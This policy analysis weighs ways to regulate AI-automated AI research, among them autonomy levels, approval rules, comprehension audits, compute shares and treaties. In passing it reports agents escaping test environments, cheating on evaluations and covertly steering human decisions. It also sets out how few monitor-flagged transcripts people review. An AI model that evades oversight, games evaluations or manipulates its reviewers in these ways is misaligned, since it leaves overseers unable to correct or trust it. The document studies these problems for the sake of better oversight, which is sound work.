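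Some evidence indicates how close the second version is. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

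Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when the human choice had been poor, so the absolute figures make the models look better than they are. The improvement between models is more informative. But choosing the next step in an investigation is a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

### Averages, task lists and supervised speed

A single project usually involves several levels. If a regulator rates each task separately in the first version of example (e), choosing the question is AL0, while designing the experiments, writing the code and running the training are all AL5. The decision about a larger run might be AL2, since the agent's summary helps the researcher make it. These five ratings average 3.4, which rounds to AL3, the level for work under close human direction, although nobody was directing the work overnight. The project as a whole is AL4,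 and its most independent parts are AL5.

A company-wide average can also hide lines of research that AI leads entirely. Two companies could each have 100 lines of research with ten tasks per line, and AI could lead 26% of the tasks in both. In the first company, AI leads two or three tasks in every line, and people are closely involved in the rest. In the second, AI leads all ten tasks, from the question to the conclusion, in 26 lines and none in the other 74. Both companies would report 26%. Pistillo and colleagues warn about this problem and want companies to disclose any line of research in which AI leads every task.

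The figures also depend on how the work is divided into tasks. If AI leads only one of ten listed tasks, writing experiment code, its share is 10%. Splitting that task into five smaller ones raises the share to 5 out of 14, or 36%, without any change in the research. Denain, Kwon and Ho tried to split a task only where its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. This is sensible, but it requires forecasting when each part will be automated, and a company that had to stay below a limit would have an incentive to choose splits that lowered its share.

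A list can also leave out important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues note that Epoch AI's list has no entry for relaxing the monitoring of agents, which could be more dangerous than many of the research decisions it does include. Epoch AI expects some gaps. It suggests that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings, as human researchers do, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research. A list of human tasks would not cover those methods.

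For a regulator that wants to slow AI progress, the most serious objection to this line is that AI can speed up research enormously while people continue to direct it. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If it takes 5% and people do it no faster than before, but AI does everything else almost instantly, research could go about 20 times faster by Amdahl's law (1 ÷ 0.05), ignoring the time that training runs need. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare, brilliant ideas. In one future it describes, people still choose the research directions while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more.

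Some acceleration has already happened under human direction. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, although about three-quarters of the company's research was still not led by AI in August. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Whichever figure is right, a ban on AL5 would not have prevented the acceleration, because none of the measured work was at that level.

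Weston and Foerster go further and recommend that people and AI work together at every stage, from identifying problems to analysing errors. They expect this to produce superintelligence sooner and more safely than autonomous self-improvement would. A rule based on who directs the research might allow their whole programme until the resulting system began to improve itself. The early stages might also be hard to classify. If a researcher suggests a topic, an AI points out a gap in the literature and the researcher turns the gap into a question, neither of them alone chose the direction.

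Human direction could still be worth protecting as a way to keep control of the research. Weston and Foerster think that people who take part at each step have more chances to steer it, and someone who knows why a project exists is better placed to stop it. But this is a reason to keep people involved however fast research moves, so a government that wanted slower progress would need another rule as well.

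### The other examples by independence and importance

The typo in example (a) shows why independence can't be the only test. If a researcher asks an assistant to correct the word, the help is AL1 or AL2. If an agent searches the code every night and corrects spelling mistakes without asking anyone, it is working at AL5, even though the task is trivial. A rule based only on the level of independence would forbid the agent, so the regulator would have to exempt decisions about low-level details.

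Writing the hyperparameter-search function in example (b) is AL3 at most, because the researcher picks the settings and their ranges. The function runs without supervision, but it only works through a fixed list. If the researcher instead asked an agent to find good settings by any method, the work would be AL4, even if the agent ended up writing the same function.

Producing the faster kernel in example (d) is AL4 work, because the agent receives a goal, tries many versions and returns the best one. A rule that allowed work only up to AL3 would forbid it. A rule based on who directs the research would allow it, since the agent only decides how to carry out an operation that people have already specified. That rule would allow any number of such kernels, even if together they halved the training time of each new model.

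How example (c) is classified depends on how the model found the averaging bug. If a researcher asked it to check that part of the program, it was assisting or collaborating. If it noticed the bug while doing something else, it identified a problem that nobody had asked about, which is the first thing Anthropic expects of an AL5 system. Even then, a person decided to make the correction and changed the line. Most people would want this kind of initiative from an assistant, but a company that feared breaking the law might instruct its models not to report problems they weren't asked to find.

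## Drawing the line by human approval and understanding

A regulator could also let AI do as much research as a company likes if a person approves the result. An inspector would then only have to check who approved it and, in stricter versions, whether that person understood it, instead of grading what the AI contributed. This would remove the bad incentive in example (c), since a model could report any bug it noticed as long as a person decided what to do about it.

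### From approval to understanding

The best-known version of this line comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries. In a 2024 consensus statement from Beijing, the participants called for a rule that an AI must not copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A person could give approval with one click. Assistance requires people to do some of the work, though the statement sets no minimum. Later writers have concentrated on approval.

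The word "itself" could also narrow the rule a great deal. Agents at frontier developers mostly work on small experimental models or on the next model, and a company could argue that neither is the agent itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap because its version of the rule covers an AI system that improves "itself or other AI systems". The paper also notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

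Their April 2025 paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. It makes four recommendations, two for each of two thresholds. A company reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and software engineers. By then, the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems and how it establishes that they are safe. It should also have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

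The second threshold concerns AI agents that could, within about a year, bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. By the time agents can do this, a company should be rapidly telling its home government about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. It should also have security that can stop outsiders and its own AI systems from stealing its critical software.

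Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as a way to communicate rather than as triggers for action, and thought most safety practices would take over two years to prepare. The first threshold may be close already. OpenAI's researchers said in a survey that they would trade 40% of headcount for their coding agents. The survey didn't measure lost productivity, but 40% isn't far from half.

The recommendation about understanding is much stricter than the 2024 Beijing statement. Clymer and colleagues want developers to know the facts and fully understand how they build their models, and not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. A manager who approves a training run because an agent recommends it would satisfy the Beijing statement's wording on approval but not this recommendation.

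### Bans on improvement without people

The political proposals of 2026 have mostly returned to the simpler idea that a person must be involved. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI, has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. The article doesn't quote him directly, but reports that he thinks AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight.

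That ban is a small part of what Bengio wants. In September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said developers must show independent experts that a system is safe both before training it and before deploying it. In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said it was urgent to stop the advance towards more capable systems that nobody is sure how to control. Either demand would restrict companies whether or not a person approved each step.

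Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a similar ban the same month. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes his planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also prohibit models from independently altering their main goals or the controls that contain them and can shut them down. Both prohibitions would hold until the government had safeguards in place and a new federal agency approved the activity. Approval would therefore come from a government official, not the researcher in charge of the project.

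The same agency would license the training and deployment of models, and employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Khanna had given CNBC a summary, and Stan had not seen the bill. It is unclear whether a full text exists yet. The published descriptions are therefore journalists' paraphrases, and a court would need more exact wording. In Stan's description, for example, "on their own" might apply both to recursive self-improvement and to changes in a model's objectives and controls, or only to the latter.

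Common Dreams paraphrases the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". If the final text used those words, nearly all present AI-assisted research would remain lawful. A request typed into a coding agent is human input, and so is the decision to try the agent's result in a larger model. A company near the limit could therefore comply by having someone type one sentence a day. Like a ban on fully autonomous (AL5) work, this wording would have affected none of the research that Anthropic measured in August 2026.

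A looser formula would have the opposite problem of covering too much. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He doesn't specify "fully autonomous" self-improvement. If he uses the term loosely, his demand covers much of what frontier developers do every day.

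In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna accepts that the systems he wants to ban do not exist yet, but says "we shouldn't get to the point where we actually are doing it". He was speaking the day before CNBC reported on his bill, about a possible treaty with China and a separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would pause some advanced AI development. He warned that if AI can train itself and people no longer train it, there is a real risk that they would lose control of it.

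There is a good case for acting early. A ban on something nobody does yet should be easier to pass because companies would have to change little, and a legislature that waited for proof might act too late. But the ban would only matter once people had no part left in the research. Their part could legally shrink from most of the work to writing one sentence a night, and the dangers of speed and lost oversight would grow as it shrank.

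The bill's prospects have improved since September, when Common Dreams reported that Republican leaders had ruled out regulating the industry while they controlled the White House and Congress. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), although President Trump could still veto a bill.

### How much people actually look at

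A rule based on approval assumes that people look at what they approve. The best figures on this come from the companies' safety monitoring, in which AI systems read the transcripts of agents' work and flag anything that looks harmful. Pistillo and colleagues combine several of Anthropic's disclosures about its most-used internal platform. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50. The total follows from the rate at which the monitors flag transcripts:

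100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

People read only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. They therefore review between one in two million and one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors escalate between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

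Hiring more reviewers would not close a gap of this size. At five minutes per transcript, reading 50 million a week would take more than 100,000 full-time staff. A single serious incident could also leave the present team far behind. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

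These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they count reviews by safety staff but not by the engineer who reads an agent's code before merging it, which is the kind of approval most rules refer to. Many transcripts also record work that nobody needs to check. But engineers are reading less code too. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as "roon", said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

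Reading a proposal doesn't guarantee an independent decision either. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the option anyway, but it is high enough to worry about. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies test approval by secretly giving their decision-makers some flawed proposals from agents and reporting how many they reject. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders test their AI monitors like this, but no company has published such a test of the people behind the monitors.

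Using AI may also leave people less able to judge its work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Bodkin and colleagues report that, in these experiments, using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly more efficient on average. Experts who hand over familiar work may lose less. But reviewers have to read and debug code, and AI researchers often work with code that is new to them.

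### Testing understanding with an oral examination

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits" to test whether the people who approve AI's work understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. If nobody could explain it adequately, the company would have to stop developing it until somebody could.

The auditors examine "contributions", which are meaningful units of work that a person or team is accountable for and that change the company's products or beliefs. Examples include a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Purpose and effect define a contribution, whatever its size, so one might consist of hundreds of small code changes or involve hundreds of agents working at once. If a company tried to evade the rules by splitting a redesign of its training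 process into 1,000 permitted changes, the auditors would treat the redesign as one contribution. They could also examine a three-line change to a reward signal.

Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did, so auditors don't have to work out AI's share.

They follow the company's plans, code changes and experiments, and choose contributions that seem important or new, or that show signs of careless review. They should also choose some at random, so that the results show trends across the company. They study the code and records before giving the team short notice of the meeting. If the meeting doesn't take place by the deadline, the contribution goes on hold as if it had failed.

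The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. No single person has to know everything, as long as each important part has somebody on the team who can explain it. The auditors look for evidence that the team had this understanding when it approved the work, so somebody who learned the material the night before the meeting should not pass. The required depth of understanding depends on the subject, as the table shows for the overnight experiments in example (e).

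| Depth | What it covers | What the team in example (e) would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves and how the team did the research | What the three recommended changes do and how the agent arrived at them |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | How much each change reduced the error and whether any experiments gave odd results |
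| Limited | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour | Nothing beyond what the field already knows about why such changes help |

The limited tier addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. A researcher has to know how the team compared learning rates, but doesn't have to explain why one works better than another, which even experts often can't explain.

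The auditors can pass a contribution, pass it on condition that the team fills some gaps, or fail it. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use. If a department fails repeatedly, it loses its power to authorise releases, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they didn't know.

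### What a sample of audits can find

Auditors could examine only a small fraction of a company's research. If a share f of its contributions would fail, and the auditors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a failure rate of 5%, that chance falls to 58%, and the auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect a general loss of understanding, and they are better suited to that than to catching a single bad change. If one contribution in 1,000 carries a flaw into the next model, 17 random audits will almost certainly miss it. To catch it, the auditors would have to recognise the contribution's importance in advance.

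They tested part of their concern on public data from 224 organisations that publish AI code, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code at the end of the period. For changes with no detectable AI use, the proportion that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, though that gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. It fell below 30% for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes.

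By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues take this as suggestive, though not conclusive, evidence of declining attention. But reviewers may be as busy as before and have far more code to read. A contributor who submits 2.83 times as much code and receives 46% as many comments per line gets about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups of changes.

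The fall in comments on code without detectable AI use is also hard to explain. Some of that code was probably written by AI without leaving a trace, and reviewers may have started to rush all their reviews. The data doesn't measure understanding, since a person can review and understand a change without commenting on it. Open-source projects also differ from frontier developers in many ways.

### Costs and objections

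No company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. Two outside auditors would spend about three months on it, or roughly 1,000 hours in total and 45 hours per audit. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings. These estimates leave out the time needed to train the auditors and give them access to internal systems. The effort is tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both already agreed to have embedded auditors.

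Finding suitable auditors would be harder than paying for them. They need to be as expert as the people they question. The few organisations that do such work mostly depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation, so an auditor who fails an important project might not be invited back. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer audits to be required by law, with auditors the company doesn't choose.

The grades also depend on the auditors' judgement. The pilot would aim for two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors asked weak questions. A company might also hide a project from the auditors, although it would struggle to get a secret project the computing power that frontier research needs.

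Some researchers would question why people need to understand the work at all, since human examination could delay good research and even make it less safe if AI reviewers eventually catch more errors than people do. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate, and that people should stay responsible until somebody makes a strong safety case for removing them. The burden of proof should fall on those who want to remove people, because agents have already escaped test environments and cheated on evaluations.

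Audits would take up more time than the hours spent in meetings, because people would have to understand the work before approving it. Somebody who needs two hours to understand a contribution can take responsibility for about four a day, however many the agents produce. A strict audit regime would therefore slow research down somewhat, which an approval rule alone would not. Companies would call this a serious burden, while a regulator worried about an intelligence explosion might see it as a benefit. The effect would be uneven, though, because a researcher who fully understands a method that doubles the speed of progress would pass the audit and could go ahead.

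### The five examples by approval and understanding

The typo correction in example (a) takes one click to approve and would hardly count as a contribution in an audit. The agent that corrects spelling every night is harder to regulate. Requiring a person to approve each correction would remove much of the agent's value. But if a person can approve the agent once and let it run, a company could use the same kind of standing approval for an agent that redesigns the training process. A regulator could allow standing approval only for harmless kinds of change, but would then have to grade contributions after all.

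The hyperparameter-search function in example (b) passes easily because the researcher planned the search and read the code before running it. It makes no difference that AI wrote every line or that the function is meant to improve a model.

Approval and understanding are also quick to check for the averaging bug in example (c), which was hard to classify by its effect on progress. A person changed the line, so a person approved the fix. To check understanding, an auditor could ask an engineer why the program got 3 when the correct average was 2.2, and which earlier models the bug had affected. An engineer who can answer has understood the fix, however much it turns out to matter.

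An engineer can approve the faster kernel in example (d) without understanding it. Automatic tests can show that it gives correct answers, but the engineer may not be able to follow 300 lines of dense code that an agent arrived at by trying 200 versions. The code's behavior belongs to the tier that requires deep understanding, and an engineer who can only report that the tests passed would probably not meet that requirement. The company could choose a slightly slower kernel that people can read, or pay an engineer to study the fast one for several days. That may be worth doing, since a kernel that is wrong only for rare inputs could damage a model without failing any test. A rule limited to safety-critical details, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, might leave out such a kernel.

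Whether the overnight experiments in example (e) are lawful depends on what the rule requires a person to do. They are lawful under a ban on improvement without human input, because the researcher set the goal. They are also lawful if approval means deciding in the morning whether to try the three changes in a larger run. But if the researcher had to approve every change to the code, the agent would finish its first experiment after eight minutes and then wait until someone was awake to approve the next change.

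An auditor would ask the researcher how the agent arrived at its three recommendations, and the researcher might not be able to answer from the summary alone. Studying all 60 experiments for ten minutes each would take ten hours, longer than the agent took to run them. The researcher could save time by concentrating on the experiments that led to the three changes, but would have to rely on the agent to identify those experiments.

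## Rules that avoid judging each contribution

Checking one night of an agent's experiments properly could take a researcher ten hours, and a frontier developer may have thousands of agents at work. Several proposals avoid judging each piece of work by limiting something easier to count or inspect, such as chips, training runs or the age of the models researchers use. They let AI do as much of the remaining research as the company likes. But these rules also need boundaries, and some are as hard to draw as the one around a "major role".

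### Shares of computing power

Experiments and training runs need chips, so a government could slow research by limiting the computing power a company uses for it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, proposes one way to do this in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve outside customers and another minimum share for safety research, preferably done in the open. They could use the rest for capabilities research, which means training stronger models and looking for better methods. The group wants to increase safety research while still letting companies earn plenty of revenue.

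*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's example figures of at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a simpler example of 80% for customers and 20% for all research and development. He thinks the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other jobs before their own, the reverse of what they are doing.

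Either version would be a big change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. If computing power divides as costs do, that company would have to raise the customers' share from at most 27% to 70%. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety in a sample week in July, so a floor of 25% of all computing would require at least four times as much computing for safety.

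Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the limit would slow research. It starts from a company that gives capabilities research 50% of its computing power, and it assumes that, for a given research model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power:

research pace ∝ √(share for capabilities research × total computing power)

Cutting the share from 50% to 5% would reduce the pace to √0.1, or about 32%, of what it would otherwise have been. But the model also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so after about 20 months, 5% of the total would equal 50% of the original total. A fixed percentage would therefore slow research without stopping it from speeding up again. A regulator who wanted a steady pace would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the number of chips.

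To enforce the shares, an inspector would need to know how the company classifies its computing. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. That doesn't separate research from customer use, because a research agent is also a finished model running on chips, like a chatbot answering a customer. Billing records could show which computing serves customers, but no similar record separates safety research from capabilities research, and genuine safety research can make models more capable. For example, the teaching method that Anthropic's agents found in April 2026 was meant to help people supervise AI, but a method that brings out more of a strong model's ability could also improve the next product.

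A company limited to 5% for capabilities research would have an incentive to label such work as safety research. Publication would at least let outsiders challenge the label. Confidential checks have made little progress. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to include a check of safety computing, but this was dropped partway through. Kokotajlo's 80/20 split avoids the distinction, but safety research would have to compete with capabilities research for the 20%.

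More efficient code also weakens a limit on chips. With the faster kernel in example (d), a company could do about 18% more training on the same 5% of its computing power, so AI could contribute a great deal to progress without breaking the rule.

This rule slows research, which improves safety only if people use the extra time well. Gan separates the danger of creating a stronger model from the danger of keeping one in use month after month. A slower pace doesn't change the danger of each advance, but it lengthens the time a company spends running dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, the computing shares increase the total risk of catastrophe. The scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, but the point doesn't depend on the exact figures.

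### The age and rank of the models researchers use

The AI Futures Project also suggests a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. It gives nine months as an example, far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The delay would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next.

This rule is much simpler to check. An inspector only has to know which model the researchers are using, and doesn't have to judge what it did. Companies can log model use automatically. The rule would ban correcting the typo in example (a) with a month-old model, but it would let a model from last year run the experiments in example (e) every night. The ban on correcting typos with a new model would matter little, since an old model can do it well. For more demanding work, the delay could matter a lot while models are improving quickly. A nine-month delay in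 November 2026 would have limited Anthropic's researchers to the models available in February, when Claude led less than 1% of their work. They would probably get more out of those models now, because they have learned to work with agents.

A rule that bars new models from AI research for nine months would need to define "new", which is difficult. Suppose a company trains last year's model further. If the nine months don't restart, the company could keep improving the old model until it matched a new one. If they do restart, even a small repair to a safety flaw would take the model away from researchers for another nine months. The regulator would also need to exempt the testing of new models, because evaluation is part of AI research and development, and developers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe.

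In June, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, suggested a limit that would apply only to the leading company (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power over the rest. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research and saying it would sabotage others who tried.

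Howard would rather open self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down. He argued that a company that calls for slower progress and has the best model should start by restraining itself.

The frontier could still advance under his rule. The leader's researchers could keep using their second-best model, which might be nearly as useful. Anthropic's staff reported large gains with Claude Mythos 5 before they had a stronger internal model. Rivals could also use the top model to build a better one. The restriction would then apply to the new leader, but the frontier would have moved. The rule looks better suited to narrowing the gap between companies, which was Howard's other aim.

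The rule would also need an official ranking of models. Different tests can put different models first, and a public ranking could miss the strongest models because the leading companies haven't released them. A company near the top would have a reason to do slightly worse on the official test. The rule would also have to define "work on frontier AI", although a cautious company could avoid the question by keeping its top model away from researchers entirely.

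### Limits on the research itself

A government could instead restrict certain research no matter who does it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind for a coalition led by the US and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

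The draft measures a training run by its total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴. The draft would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip), or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a prohibited run.

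Limits on training weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

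The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI models more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. *The Closing Window* (2026), which describes a similar regime, gives the example of distributed training, which spreads a run across chips in different places. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and would exempt AI for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work. Governments could therefore check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

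Under such a treaty, whether research is legal doesn't depend on how much of it AI does. The overnight experiments in example (e) would be legal for a self-driving car's vision system but probably illegal for a general language model, whether an agent or a person ran them. The difficulty is deciding which research makes general models more capable.

The AI Futures Project would leave more research legal. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the US and China would audit each other's data centres and gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. They would avoid raising it too slowly, partly because the deal might collapse before they had made AI safe. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a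 consortium would then decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a company that broke the deal could immediately gain a large advantage by using all the banned methods.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a case that regulators would find hard to judge. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and the Indian regulator approves. Academics then notice that the model seems subtly smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and the US have probably copied the method. The commenter doubted that governments could slow progress by more than a factor of two this way, and thought chips would be easier to control because they are physical. The ambiguity in this example is realistic,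 since data that makes answers more pleasant can also make them better.

The draft treaty also assumes that governments act early. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. AI has taken over a great deal of research since they wrote the draft in November 2025. *The Closing Window* considers what inspectors would have to do once dangerous models existed. They could search everything the models were doing for prohibited work, such as AI research, or they could allow chips to run only approved models. Even small clusters would need monitoring, and the task might be prohibitively difficult. Searching for AI research would also bring back the problem of separating major contributions from trivial ones, because the search would find both a corrected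 typo in a training script and a redesign of the training process.

### Limits on capability and risk

A capability limit applies to the finished system, so it doesn't matter who built it or how. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would set such a limit by prohibiting anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who tried to violate or get around the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

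Their summary defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if a developer could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle.

The agency would have to interpret much of the wording. "Match" is a lower threshold than most people would expect from a ban on superintelligence, and "human" could mean an average person or the best expert in each field. AI systems have already proved famous theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, but OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Depending on which tasks the agency chose and how it scored them,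 today's best models might be close to the limit or well below it. "Advanced AI development", which would determine what companies had to stop doing at first, is just as open to interpretation.

Timing is a more serious weakness. The agency can only test a system that exists, and with a fast enough feedback loop, a company might pass the limit between two tests. *A Narrow Path* tried to prevent this accident by restricting AI's role in research. A capability limit works best when progress is slow enough for testing to keep up, so it may need to be combined with one of the other rules.

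The AI Futures Project has also suggested limiting the risk directly. Each frontier company could incur at most a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. This ceiling is looser than it sounds. If a company stayed at the limit for a year, the monthly risks would add up to 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe would be:

1 − e⁻⁰·¹² ≈ 11%

This proposal targets the risk people fear more directly than any other here, but nobody knows how to measure that risk. Gan points out that researchers have never measured how much a month of safety work reduces it. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need at least 17 months to bring the most capable model under the ceiling. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the company would need twice as long. Two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor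 of two, and whether the company could continue would depend on whose estimate was used.

### Thresholds for a danger that may not arrive

IFP doesn't think the present level of automation justifies slowing anything down, but it wants the government to have a plan ready. Under its version of "pacing", the government would specify which automated research activities were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to other work. The company could spread the benefits of existing AI by serving more customers or building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It could also make further automation safer, through research on the models themselves or better defences in society.

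IFP also gives five criteria for choosing policies in the meantime. A policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage. And it should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

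The cap on AI-written code discussed earlier would fail the first two of these tests, since it would restrict harmless programming. A unilateral pause might fail the fourth. IFP's plan allows much faster progress than today's, as long as jumps like the one that came with Claude Mythos don't happen every day.

Conditional thresholds could also help people who disagree about the effects of automation to compromise. Those who expect little change can accept a threshold they think no company will ever cross, while those who expect explosive progress get a rule that applies when it starts. This is an advantage over a ban that both sides have to argue about now, although they would still have to agree on how to recognise when explosive progress has started.

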